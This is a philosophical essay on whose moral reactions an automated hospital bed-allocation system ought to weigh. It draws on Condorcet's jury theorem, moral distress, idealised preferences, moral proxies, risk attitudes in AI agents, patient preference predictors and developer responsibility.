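Kass puts weight on revulsion being widespread, and it seems natural to trust a reaction more when many people share it. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this is justified. Suppose that one of two options is right, that each of 11 people has a 60% chance of picking it, and that they judge independently. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

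$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75.$$

So 11 fairly unreliable judges make one rather better judge. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 11, independent | Majority of 101, independent | Any number copying one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% | 60% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% | 40% |

Asking more people adds nothing if they all copy one source, or, in a majority vote, if more than half of them do. If six of the 11 nurses on a ward adopt the senior consultant's opinion, those six are always a majority, so the ward's vote is right exactly as often as she is.

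The bottom row is more worrying because it covers people who are wrong more often than right. A larger independent group of them is less reliable, and 101 of them are almost certain to go wrong. A poll can't show which row a group is in, because a hundred people who share a prejudice produce the same result as a hundred who share an insight. Someone could test the group on similar questions with known answers, but there are no agreed right answers about intensive-care beds.

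This connects the arithmetic with Nussbaum's and Singer's objections. If a society teaches its members to find some group disgusting, the disgust of a million people is closer to one piece of evidence than to a million. If evolution gave everybody the same response to close-range violence, even agreement across every culture might add little. Agreement counts for more when it comes from people whose reactions have different origins. In the bed case, it would be some evidence against counting years of life if the ashamed engineer, a priest and an economist objected to it for separate reasons. A system that counted thousands of online comments on the newspaper story would mostly be counting people who had read each other's comments.

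### Distress and moral injury

A moral reaction can be unpleasant for the person who has it even if it is no evidence that the act was wrong. Nussbaum draws this distinction for disgust. Nuisance law protects people from a neighbour's disgusting smell because it is unpleasant to live with, and nobody has to claim that it is immoral. Kass, by contrast, would treat disgust as a sign that an act is wrong even if it took place in private, with nobody there to be offended.

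In hospitals, the people most exposed to this kind of harm are often the staff. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term *moral distress* in 1984 for what nurses experience when they know the right thing to do but institutional constraints make it nearly impossible. Clinicians first applied the term *moral injury* to soldiers. It means lasting psychological damage from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. By Jameton's definition, the nurse in the bed case isn't morally distressed, because she can't say what she should have done instead, although some later writers include this kind of uncertainty. Her colleague, who is sure the older patient should have had the bed but has to wheel in the younger one, fits the definition exactly.

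Corley, Elswick and colleagues (2001), in *Development and Evaluation of a Moral Distress Scale*, surveyed 214 American hospital nurses, and 15% said they had left a job because of moral distress. Williamson, Stevelink and Greenberg (2018), in *Occupational Moral Injury and Mental Health*, combined 13 studies and found that exposure to events that could cause moral injury accounted for about 9% of the variation in symptoms of post-traumatic stress and 5% in depression. These associations are modest and don't show that the events caused the symptoms, since people who are already depressed may be more likely to remember an event as a betrayal of their values.

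Giving the decision to a machine could make staff feel better or worse. They may feel less guilty because they didn't choose, as Feier and colleagues' experiment on delegation suggests. But a nurse can't argue with the bed system as she could with a consultant, and having to act on a decision she can't influence is the situation Jameton described.

On one night, the nurses' distress can hardly outweigh a difference of seven expected years of life between the patients. Over several years it might, because if the rule drives nurses out, the hospital will have to close beds and more patients will die. That calculation doesn't depend on whether the nurses are right. The hospital could also reduce the distress without changing the rule, by sharing out the worst shifts or giving staff time to talk afterwards. But if the nurses are right, these measures would make staff comfortable with an injustice.

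Counting distress regardless of its basis also has the ugly consequence of giving weight to prejudice. A nurse who hates foreigners may be miserable when one of them gets the bed, and her misery would count as much as anybody's. Whether to exclude such distress is part of a wider dispute about *external preferences*, which concern what other people do or receive.

### Claims that don't depend on being right

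A competent adult can refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life. Her doctors may be sure that she is making a moral or religious mistake, and they may be right, but they are still not allowed to give her the blood. The right would be useless if it lapsed whenever somebody thought she was mistaken, because people only override refusals they disagree with. She has authority over what happens to her body because it is hers, whether or not she has good judgement.

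The right to a hearing is weaker and easier to satisfy. A court hears a defendant even if a camera recorded the crime, partly because he might offer evidence the court missed. But most people would still object if an infallible court sentenced defendants without letting them speak. The sentence changes the defendant's life, so the court owes him an account of its reasons and a chance to answer them. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, note that leaving bail decisions entirely to an algorithm may be illegal because defendants have the right to be heard by a competent human judge.

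Consent can't settle who gets the bed. If the hospital needed the agreement of everyone it passed over, either patient could block the other, and both would die. The older patient may refuse the bed for herself, but she has no right to stop the hospital from giving it to someone else. An engineer who refuses to write the rule is also claiming authority only over her own actions. The son has no right to veto the decision about his mother. He can plausibly claim a right to be heard, but the hospital can hear him and still decide against him.

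Some reactions therefore shouldn't be weighed. If the older patient turns down the bed, the system shouldn't take a few points off her score and then assign her the bed anyway. The son hasn't had a hearing if nobody reads the objection he types into a form, even if software counts it as negative sentiment and adjusts a score. Somebody has to consider his reasons and have the power to act on them.

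### Actual and idealised reactions

The son was outraged partly because he thought arriving first gave his mother a right to the bed. He might change his mind if he knew more about how intensive care works. Some writers on AI think a machine should follow *idealised reactions*, the reactions people would have if they were better informed, more impartial or more reflective.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the most ambitious proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagined a very powerful AI that would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up closer together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. He thought preventing an action should require less agreement than starting one. He wanted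 to keep the programmers from imposing their values on everyone else's future.

In *Moral AI* (2024), Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer describe a method closer to what a hospital could try, using kidney allocation as their example. Researchers ask people which features of a patient should matter, have them choose between two patients at a time, and build a model of how each person decides. They can then correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias. If someone says that race should make no difference but tends to choose white patients, the researchers can remove the influence of race from that person's predicted choices. The corrected judgements, combined across many people, would guide or check the decision.

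The obvious objection is that whoever idealises people's reactions also decides the outcome. One designer might treat the engineer's shame at marking people down for age as squeamishness about numbers, which would fade if she thought clearly about the years of life at stake. Another might treat everybody else's comfort with the rule as prejudice against the old. Both would claim to be removing a bias, but they would derive opposite rules from the same interviews. Yudkowsky asks that the extrapolation itself be done as people would wish, but the programmers still have to choose a starting point, which may affect the result. For example, somebody must first choose whether people reflect alone or together, a question Baum raises.

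The objection has less force against small corrections than large ones. Telling the son a fact and asking him again involves hardly any control over his answer, and he may not give the one the hospital expects. If he learns that the bed would have raised his mother's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and the other patient's by only 30, he may be angrier than before. Removing a bias that a person disowns, as in the example of race, also leaves that person partly in charge. But predicting what someone would think after a thousand years of reflection gives them no practical way to object that the prediction is wrong.

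Idealising also makes sense only for some purposes. If the hospital wants evidence, a better-informed reaction is usually better evidence. But harm depends on the distress people actually feel, so a nurse who can't sleep is harmed even if a wiser version of her would sleep soundly. Claims depend on actual reactions too. A doctor who operates on a patient because she *would* have consented if she were more rational has operated without her consent. A system that relied entirely on idealised reactions could therefore be right about the rule and still injure and wrong the people who live under it.

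### Reactions to a machine deciding

Some of the newspaper readers are appalled at the use of age. Others would accept the same rule from a doctor but are appalled that a machine applied it. The hospital needs to tell these reactions apart, because changing the rule would not address the second group's objection.

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. In all four areas, people disliked having machines make moral decisions, and this dislike was associated with the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. The dislike persisted even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray also tried to make machines more acceptable, for instance by limiting them to advice or making them seem more expert. Some attempts showed promise, but they conclude that the aversion is difficult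 to eliminate.

Newer work suggests that the machine's task makes a big difference. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) told people about a company that had either an AI or a human executive check whether it followed existing ethical rules. In each case the company had a financial motive to cheat.

| Setting | Participants | Rating with AI | Rating with human | Difference in standard deviations |
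|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes | 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| Milk | 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 | 0.42 |
| T-shirts | 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| Banking | 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 | 0.73 |

People preferred the AI in every setting, apparently because they suspected it less of ulterior motives. In the banking study, they rated its ulterior motives at 3.02 on a seven-point scale, against 4.36 for the human. Three of the four comparisons measured only whether people would buy the product, and nobody's life was at stake, so the results may not carry over to a hospital. But the bed system also applies a rule that people have already chosen. The son might prefer it to a consultant if he suspected that she was a friend of the younger patient.

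How a system is described also affects how people react to it. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described an AI as autonomous, as sentient, as both or as neither. Calling it sentient did more to make people attribute a mind to it and give AI moral consideration, while calling it autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. The experiments didn't test moral decisions, but the results suggest that a hospital could change the public's reaction to a system that allocates beds by rewriting its leaflet, even if the allocations stayed the same.

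Blame shows more clearly what people are reacting to. Lima and colleagues ran three studies with 1,153 participants, two of them about a hospital that used an AI system to prioritise emergency patients. In one version, a woman came in after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and waited eight hours after the system classed her as non-critical. Some participants read that a doctor then saw her and prescribed medication, while others read that she had a heart attack and died. The system gave no explanation for its decision, a medical explanation, or the explanation that she was a woman.

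In this study of 406 participants, the discriminatory explanation mainly increased blame for the developer, and the patient's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. These effects were medium-sized, accounting for about 6% and 7% of the variation in blame that other factors left unexplained. For blame of the AI, the figure was only 2% in each case. Across all three studies, unfairness made almost no difference to how much people blamed the AI. Whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all mattered far more. Participants also thought that the hospital (average rating 4.71 on a scale from 0 to 6) and the developer (4.40) had more of an obligation than the AI (3.26) to make sure the decision was correct.

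So anger at the machine is poor evidence about whether its decision was fair, while anger at the developer is somewhat better. But if Semler is right that delegating some moral decisions wrongs the people affected, those who object to a machine deciding may have noticed a real wrong that a fairer rule wouldn't remove. Their distress is also real, and so is any claim they have to a human decision-maker.

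The hospital can separate the two reactions with a simple experiment. It describes the same decision to two similar groups, telling one that a consultant made it and the other that the system did. Objections equally common in both groups concern the rule, and any extra objections in the second group concern the machine. Rozin's two vials also had the same smell but different labels. Those labels did not change what was in the air, but people who object to a machine choosing between two patients may have a good reason to care who chose.

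## On whose behalf a machine decides

The bed system could be acting for the consultant who used to choose between patients, the hospital group that runs the system, or the company that wrote its rule. If it acts for one of them, that party's moral views seem to have a special claim to shape its decisions, whether or not those views are correct. Similarly, a lawyer who thinks her client is foolish to reject a settlement must still reject it if he insists.

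An artificial agent is a *moral proxy* if it decides on behalf of a person, as an extension of that person's agency. The idea comes from medicine, where relatives and doctors have long had to decide for patients who can't decide for themselves.

### Deciding for a patient

Suppose the older patient had arrived unconscious, and the doctors had asked her son whether she would accept the last bed. Under the standard of *substituted judgement*, a proxy makes the decision the patient would have made. The son thinks his mother should have the bed because she came first, but she would want the younger patient to have it. If he knows this, he has to refuse the bed for her, however outraged he is, because his own moral reaction isn't supposed to count.

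*Technology as Moral Proxy* (Millar, 2015) describes the ideal proxy as a conduit for the patient's wishes, who in a sense makes no decision at all. Real proxies often know only part of what the patient wanted, and have to keep their own preferences out of the answer. Others can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. Millar cites a Canadian case about a severely disabled seven-year-old boy whose parents refused a routine operation to unblock a shunt that drained fluid from his brain. They believed it would only prolong a life of suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia decided that refusing was not in the boy's best interests. A child that young has few settled values for a proxy to apply, so the proxy usually has to ask what would be good for the child instead.

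Doctors once made many of these decisions themselves, even for patients who were able to decide. Overriding people's choices for their own good is called *paternalism*, and medical ethics has largely turned against it. Doctors now explain the options, and a competent patient chooses.

### The defibrillator and the tunnel

Millar extends the idea of a proxy to devices. His main example is Jane, a fictional patient whose heart sometimes falls into a dangerous rhythm. Surgeons implant a defibrillator, which monitors her heartbeat and shocks her heart when it detects trouble. Three years later, at a meeting, it gives her several series of shocks, each like a kick from a horse. Her doctors tell her that the device performed perfectly and saved her life.

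If Jane had an implanted defibrillator and were dying of something unrelated to her heart, she might not want anybody to restart her heart. A paramedic would need to know that, but the defibrillator will shock her regardless if her heart stops while it is switched on. Its setting therefore answers the moral question of whether to try to resuscitate her. On Millar's account, the device acts as a proxy for whoever chose the setting. In a 2014 conference paper, he applies this to any technology that provides a "material answer" to a moral question that comes up in its use. His account doesn't require the device to have a mind, because designers can treat it *as if* it were a proxy and then ask whose proxy it is.

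Jane can't switch the defibrillator off herself. Millar thinks designers should give patients as much control over such settings as they reasonably can, and should explain any default that has moral consequences. He accepts that devices need safeguards against accidents, but he is wary of making a competent patient go through an expert to turn one off. In *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, Pullman and Hodgkinson describe a real patient who wanted his defibrillator taken out. It had saved his life at least twice, and his doctors warned that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. The hospital's ethics consultants judged him competent, but the consultation took more than eight months.

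Millar's other example is Steve, who is riding in a driverless car on a mountain road. A child trips and falls in front of a narrow tunnel. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. If its engineers programmed it always to protect the occupant, it acts as their proxy, although Steve may think he ought to risk his own life for a child. Millar considers it paternalistic to leave Steve out of the decision, even if the engineers happen to make the choice he would have made. In his view the choice belongs to Steve because Steve's life, not the manufacturer's, is directly at risk.

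The tunnel case is very different from the defibrillator case because the child's life is also at risk. Jane's setting mainly affects her own body, while Steve's determines whether somebody else's child lives. If engineers make the car save Steve against his will, they are treating him paternalistically. If they make it swerve, they are overriding him for the child's sake, so he would need an objection other than paternalism. Millar's argument is therefore strong when people want to take a risk themselves, but much weaker when they want to impose one on others.

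### Letting users choose

Some writers on driverless cars want *personalisable ethics settings*, which would let each owner adjust how their car trades off the safety of its occupants against that of other people. Supporters usually argue that a compulsory setting would be paternalistic. Thoma (2022) points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this could be true only if the decision was legitimately the owner's, which is the question at issue.

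She finds more promise in an argument from *liberal neutrality*, the principle that governments and other powerful bodies shouldn't impose one view where reasonable people disagree. A state that can't settle which religion is true can let each person choose one. Similarly, a regulator that can't settle how much risk a driver may take to spare a stranger could let each owner choose a setting.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller reply, in a paper that Thoma discusses, that free choice could leave everybody worse off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an owner who picks the selfish setting lowers the yearly risk to each person in her own car by one in a million, but adds a total of three in a million to the risks of other people in the town. Choosing it makes her own passengers safer whatever other owners do. But if every owner chooses it, the risk to an average car's passengers falls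 by one in a million because of their own setting and rises by three in a million because of everybody else's. They would all be safer under a compulsory altruistic setting.

Owners needn't be selfish to end up in this position. A parent who believes she has a special duty to the children in her car would reason the same way, and her children would also be safer if nobody could choose the selfish setting. Thoma adds that a compulsory rule of this kind needn't violate neutrality, since people with different moral views could all accept it for their own reasons. She compares this to fuel-efficient driving, where each driver gains from speed but everyone suffers from the emissions.

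This reply works because one car's setting changes the risks that other people face. Where each decision affects only its own outcome, users can't make such a bargain, and a compulsory rule may give some of them nothing they want.

### One rescue or a thousand

The *moral proxy problem*, as Thoma calls it, is the question of whom an artificial agent should act for. She distinguishes *low-level agents*, who would have faced a single choice if there were no machine, from *high-level agents*, who can control many such choices at once. The consultant on duty is a low-level agent, while the company and a health ministry that regulates its product are high-level agents.

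Thoma mainly argues that when outcomes are uncertain, a decision that is good from one point of view need not be good from the other. Suppose an artificial rescue centre has one team and two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, so it would save 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks a human dispatcher who wants to be sure of saving somebody could still send the team to the first accident without being irrational or immoral. If the chance of saving three people were only 34%, the average would be 1.02, still slightly more than one, but it would be very hard to say what was wrong with choosing the certain rescue.

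A designer has to decide how the centre will handle every such case. If it takes the gamble *n* times, each with an independent chance *p* of saving three people, then the average number saved and the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, are

$$\text{average} = 3np, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = 3\sqrt{np(1-p)}.$$

| Chance of saving three | Number of choices | Saved by the certain option | Average saved by gambling | Standard deviation | Chance that gambling saves fewer |
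|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 150 | 15 | 0.04% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 47 | practically zero |
| 34% | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.4 | 66% |
| 34% | 100 | 100 | 102 | 14 | 46% |
| 34% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 45 | 33% |

If the gamble has a 50% chance of success, the cautious policy saves about 500 fewer people than gambling over a thousand choices. A designer who preferred caution would seem unreasonably timid, though a dispatcher who made the same choice once would not. In the 34% version, the designer's case for gambling is much weaker. Over a thousand choices, gambling still has about a one in three chance of saving fewer people than caution, and it would take roughly 27,000 choices to reduce that chance to one in a hundred. Few rescue services will ever face so many. A high-level agent therefore has good reason to ignore risk only if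 the gamble is clearly better on average or there are very many choices.

The calculation also needs the choices to be independent, which is hard to achieve with copies of one program. Good and bad luck at different accidents tend to cancel out, but an error in the software that estimates the chances would affect every rescue. The gamble beats the certain option only if the true chance is above one in three. If the software estimates 34% and the true chance is 32%, a thousand gambles save about 960 people on average, while the certain option would save 1,000, and repetition makes the loss more certain. Distrust of the estimate may be a better reason for a dispatcher to be cautious than a dislike of risk.

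In Thoma's other case, a driverless car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it moves to the right, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills the two people in a car coming up behind. The car's own passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if the car stays in lane and 0.002 if it changes lanes, but Thoma thinks many people would stay, even after reflection, to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 independent encounters, staying in lane kills about 300 people on average and changing lanes about 200, with standard deviations of about 17 and 20, so changing lanes is almost certain to kill fewer people.

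### What repetition can't settle

Engineers usually try to build *risk-neutral* systems, which choose the option with the best average result, however widely the results might vary. They give each of the system's goals a weight and have it maximise the expected total. This allows for some caution, because a person who prefers a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300 may simply get less use out of the second and third hundred pounds than out of the first. But the third life saved is worth as much as the first, so a dispatcher who prefers the certain rescue is averse to risk itself. Thoma observes that the standard design method rules out this kind of risk aversion, and that engineers who use it have in effect sided with the high-level agents, mostly without discussing it.

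The dispatcher and the designer aren't contradicting each other, because they are different people facing different problems. One person who refused the gamble every time it came up singly, but accepted it in batches of a hundred, would have trouble squaring this with the usual theory of rational choice. A reader of Thoma's shorter essay on the rescue case objected that a dispatcher may reasonably go to either accident, so copying her gives the programmer no answer. To get round this, Thoma's paper suggests letting users choose a risk setting, or having the designer adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, on the principle that people should be careful when they choose for somebody else.

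The bed rule shows how much must be settled before anyone can appeal to the long run. Assume that the two patients' chances of survival are independent and that the same choice comes up on a thousand nights.

| Who gets the bed | Chance that both patients die on a given night | Average survivors in 1,000 nights | Average years of life gained in 1,000 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older patient | 36% | 700 | 10,000 |
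| The younger patient | 54% | 500 | 17,000 |

A consultant who dreaded losing both patients would choose the older one. An engineer looking at a thousand nights would see that this choice saves about 7,000 fewer years of life, which is the kind of reason Thoma thinks high-level agents should find decisive. But he would also see that his own rule saves about 200 fewer lives. In the rescue case everybody agreed to count lives and disagreed only about risk. In the hospital people disagree about whether to count lives or years, and both totals grow with the number of nights. The high-level view therefore makes the stakes clearer but doesn't show which total matters.

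### The cost of either answer

Thoma thinks both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If machines act for low-level agents, designers must sometimes build products that they know will almost certainly cause more deaths overall, and regulators must let them. If machines act for high-level agents, companies or governments will take over choices that many separate people used to make, and users will live with decisions they wouldn't have made. She says the right answer may depend on the context.

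A designer also cannot compromise by declaring that the machine acts for everybody. Someone has to decide whether the problem is one rescue or a thousand before anyone can work out the best solution. Even if the dispatchers and the designers negotiated, they would first have to agree on which problem they were solving.

This is a problem for the popular view that users and designers share responsibility for what a machine does. Thoma thinks that people who will have to answer for a choice can fairly ask for it to be justified from their own standpoint. If the cars are cautious because their owners would be, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the extra deaths across the fleet. If rescue centres always take the gamble, it seems unfair to blame a local dispatcher on the night when nobody survives and she could have saved one person for certain. The designer and the dispatcher can't both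 get the justification they can fairly ask for.

Part of the problem eases if the company and the hospital group answer for different things, so that neither has to defend the other's choice. The company can answer for the bed rule, which it chose with thousands of patients in mind, and the hospital group can answer for buying the system and for how its staff use it. This still leaves people like the nurse, who are close to the harm but control nothing. Thoma notes that users often witness the event, remember it and feel responsible, and that this is a considerable burden for someone whose judgement nobody tried to build into the system.

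Luck is a reason to assign responsibility at a level above the individual owner. Two owners may buy the same car and choose the same settings, but only one may ever encounter a stumbling pedestrian. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose argument Thoma reports, think it unfair to single out the unlucky owner and would hold all users of that type of car responsible as a group. Thoma points out that holding the manufacturer responsible would also solve the problem.

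### Answering for a proxy

In ordinary life, people answer for what their proxies do. Sweeney's *Avatars as Proxies* (2023) considers digital avatars that might one day attend meetings or vote for their owners. Following the philosopher Luciano Floridi, she says that a full proxy both *stands for* a person, by representing them, and *stands in for* them, by acting in their place. Someone who keeps your place in a queue stands in for you but doesn't represent you, so you don't answer for it if he insults the next person in line.

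When a full proxy acts within its role, the act counts as the represented person's own. If Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting, Bill has voted and must accept the consequences. If John also starts a fight there, Bill isn't responsible, because the arrangement covered only the vote. People know most such limits from custom, without stating them. They don't yet have settled customs for machines, and companies have had to keep some of their chatbots' promises but not others. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised a bereaved customer. But when a user tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into offering him a new car for one dollar, the dealer didn't have to sell it.

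Sweeney's main worry is that a proxy must often act without knowing what the represented person would do. Bill may have told John how to vote, but not what to do if Bill's candidate withdraws or is exposed as a fraud on the morning of the vote. A human proxy fills such gaps by using common sense and asking around. An automated proxy would fill them with a prediction, and Bill would be answerable for it. Having the proxy do nothing when its prediction is uncertain doesn't solve the problem, because its predictions would often be uncertain and abstaining can also do harm. Sweeney also worries that employers might welcome the arrangement because it gives them a named employee to blame if that employee's digital proxy makes a disastrous decision.

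The hospital could do something similar without any avatars. If it describes the bed system as the consultant's assistant and asks her to sign each allocation, the system formally acts for her. But she didn't choose its rule, and she may not have time to question the result. A proxy relationship that makes her answerable should also give her some control over how the system decides.

### Agents that act for one person

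AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, look more like proxies than the bed system does. An agent may send emails in its user's name, book her travel or manage her savings. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024), a report that OpenAI helped to fund, asks what attitude to risk such an agent should have. In its example, two diners, Nate and Kate, agree that restaurant A is more than twice as good as restaurant B. They also agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain to get one at B. Nate tries A and Kate books B. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the chances of getting a table couldn't make the choice that each of them would make.

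Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should copy her attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to get good results. Its developers set its attitude to risk or keep it within limits, as a fund manager offers cautious, moderate and aggressive portfolios. They find the proxy model most plausible for an assistant that writes in its user's name, because other people will attribute its behaviour to her.

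The choice between the models depends partly on why people care about risk. Imagine a cautious saver whose adviser secretly bets her pension on something reckless and wins. If she is cautious only to make sure she has enough money, she has lost nothing of value, and an agent may be free to use a better strategy than hers. But if it matters to her for its own sake that nobody gambles with her pension, the adviser has deprived her of something even though she is richer, and an agent should defer to her.

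If agents copied their users' attitudes to risk, many would be cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people chose between safer and riskier lotteries. Depending on the condition, between 56% and 81% of them were risk averse, and only 13% to 29% were risk neutral. Other users take too many risks. If a driver likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit, his car shouldn't adopt his attitude to risk. Developers could let an agent copy its user within limits, and Clatterbuck and colleagues list several arrangements between complete deference and a single fixed attitude for everybody. How far developers are entitled to impose those limits is a separate question.

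Personal agents also blur Thoma's distinction. A dispatcher may face her terrible choice once in a career, but an agent that looks after one person's affairs for years makes thousands of small bets for the same user. This puts the user in something like the designer's position with respect to her own life. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce hypothetical figures in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, but the aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44%, compared with 14% for the conservative one. An agent that copied its user's nervousness about each investment could leave her with much less than she would want in hindsight. To act for her, it has to find out whether she would rather be represented one decision at a time or over the whole period.

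Many people would rather not hand over everything. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve (2026)* asked adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios and found that the amount they wanted to automate varied greatly between areas of life. In their own words, people often described an AI doing much of the work while a human keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment (2025)* supports their caution with a proof that, for idealised rational agents, handing over every decision to an agent with different values makes sense only if those values are almost perfectly aligned with one's own. The proof still allows more limited delegation, which people routinely practise with lawyers and travel agents whose values they don't share.

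Having the final say doesn't fully protect users from an AI's influence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons (2026)* cites earlier work showing that AI suggestions can influence the opinions people express even when they approve the text themselves. A proxy who persuaded his principal how to vote each time would no longer be just passing on the principal's views, and an AI agent that drafts its user's moral objections for her to approve may also be doing more than passing on hers.

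### Predicting what a patient would want

The guessing problem also arises in medicine, when someone must choose treatment for a patient who cannot. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling (2025)*, a study of AI agents for planning future medical care, notes that human proxies often reinterpret or override a patient's preferences under stress or conflict. Some bioethicists have therefore proposed *patient preference predictors*, statistical models that estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. The simplest would use facts such as age and diagnosis, while a more personal version would learn from the patient's past writings or decisions.

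Researchers can test a human proxy by asking a patient and a relative separately about the same hypothetical case and counting how often their answers match. They can test a model the same way. But overall accuracy may hide a pattern in the mistakes. Suppose 80 out of 100 similar patients would accept intensive care. A model that predicts acceptance for all of them is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about all 20 who would refuse, and those patients most need a proxy who knows them. A relative who was right only 75% of the time might still recognise most of the patients who would refuse.

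The older patient in the bed case is one of them. Most people with her prospects would presumably want the bed, and a model based on age and diagnosis would predict that she does too. But she would turn it down because she thinks someone else should have it, and her medical record doesn't contain that moral judgement. Her son might know about it from years of conversation, but he also has the strongest motive to forget it.

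Even a correct prediction may not be enough for substituted judgement. If a model correctly predicts a patient's refusal because people from her district usually refuse, it hasn't based the answer on her values. Some patients wouldn't mind as long as the answer was right, but others would feel that nobody had consulted them. A hospital could avoid part of this dispute by asking patients, while they can still answer, whether they would accept a prediction and how much weight their relatives' word should have against it.

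Another weakness of the tests that use imagined situations is that they compare the proxy's answer with what a healthy or only slightly ill person says about a situation she has never been in, and people can change their minds once they are in it. A predictor with a perfect score would only have matched the patient's earlier opinion. Greater accuracy wouldn't answer the moral question of whether that opinion should bind her now.

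### People who are nobody's principal

A proxy acts for a *principal*, the person it represents. The proxy view explains nearly everything that matters in the defibrillator case, because Jane is the principal and her own life is at stake. In most of the other cases, someone other than the principal bears the risk. Neither Steve nor the manufacturer is a proxy for the child at the tunnel. Thoma's driverless car must endanger either a pedestrian or two strangers in another car. Its own passenger is safe, so neither the passenger nor the designer is choosing a risk for themselves.

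The proxy view does imply one limit on what a machine may do to such people, because nobody can hand over a permission they don't have. If Steve may not run down a child to save himself, his car may not do it for him, however faithfully it represents him. Likewise, a hospital can't excuse an unjust allocation by showing that the consultant would have made the same one. But the proxy view doesn't determine where those limits lie, so someone has to work out separately what Steve owes the child and whether, for instance, two people who face the same harm are each owed an equal chance of escaping it.

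The two patients are in the child's position. On any of the answers considered so far, the bed system acts for the consultant, the hospital group, the company or the public authority that regulates them, not for the patients competing for the bed. It couldn't be a faithful proxy for both patients if both wanted the bed, because it would have to give the same bed to each of them. If the consultant had chosen in person, the son could have asked her why his mother was refused. He still needs someone to ask when a machine chooses, even if it chooses exactly as she would have.

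## The developers' moral views

The son's questions would eventually reach the company that built the bed system, where the lead engineer approves of the rule and a colleague is ashamed of it. Developers can claim that their moral views deserve more weight than a distant newspaper reader's because they will have to answer for the system, can't build it without making some moral choices, and shouldn't be made to take part in something they think is wrong.

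### Answering for what they build

If the bed rule turns out to be cruel, many people will blame the company, as participants in Lima and colleagues' hospital study blamed the developer. It seems unfair to hold developers responsible for a choice while telling them their opinion of it doesn't matter.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, gives a version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. When the parties that instruct Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic wants its own official decisions to prevail. Its reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and it claims no special wisdom or virtue.

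But someone else could make the choice and would then be responsible for it. If a health ministry wrote the bed rule and the company only turned it into code, the ministry would answer for counting years of life and the company would answer for bugs. People will blame the company if it chooses the rule, but this shows only that whoever chooses should answer for the choice, not that the company should choose.

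Some developers also accept less responsibility than the argument assumes. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) reports interviews with eight people working on three AI projects for healthcare in Finland. The interviewees felt accountable for keeping data secure and code free of errors, but they counted only physical harm as harm and thought their systems couldn't cause any. One of them, whose project aimed to detect social marginalisation, admitted that it might misdirect a region's funds but said nobody would die of it. The team behind a diagnostic tool thought it was enough to stress that the tool didn't make the formal diagnosis. Eight interviews from 2019 can't show how developers think today. Still, a company that passes responsibility to its customers like this can't also claim authority over the rule on the grounds that it is responsible.

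### Choices they can't avoid

A ministry may order the company to rank patients by expected years gained, but the engineers still have to decide what the system does when an unconscious man arrives without papers. If they assume he has average health for his apparent age, they will sometimes give the bed to someone who can't benefit from it. If they assume the worst, they put homeless people at the back of the queue. They also have to decide whether to treat a two-week difference in expected life as a tie, and the ministry may not have considered either question.

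The company therefore has to use some moral judgement of its own, but it doesn't have to follow its own preferences. Similarly, an executor has to choose who gets a dead woman's piano, but should go by what the woman and her family wanted, not by which nephew the executor likes best. The engineers can consult doctors and patients, pick the default that a hospital can most easily change, and write down what they assumed. They still need their own judgement to decide whom to consult, as Baum's circularity argument implies.

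Developers are high-level agents in Thoma's sense, so they can see the effects of a default over thousands of nights, but they can't learn from those effects whether to count lives or years of life.

### Refusing and imposing

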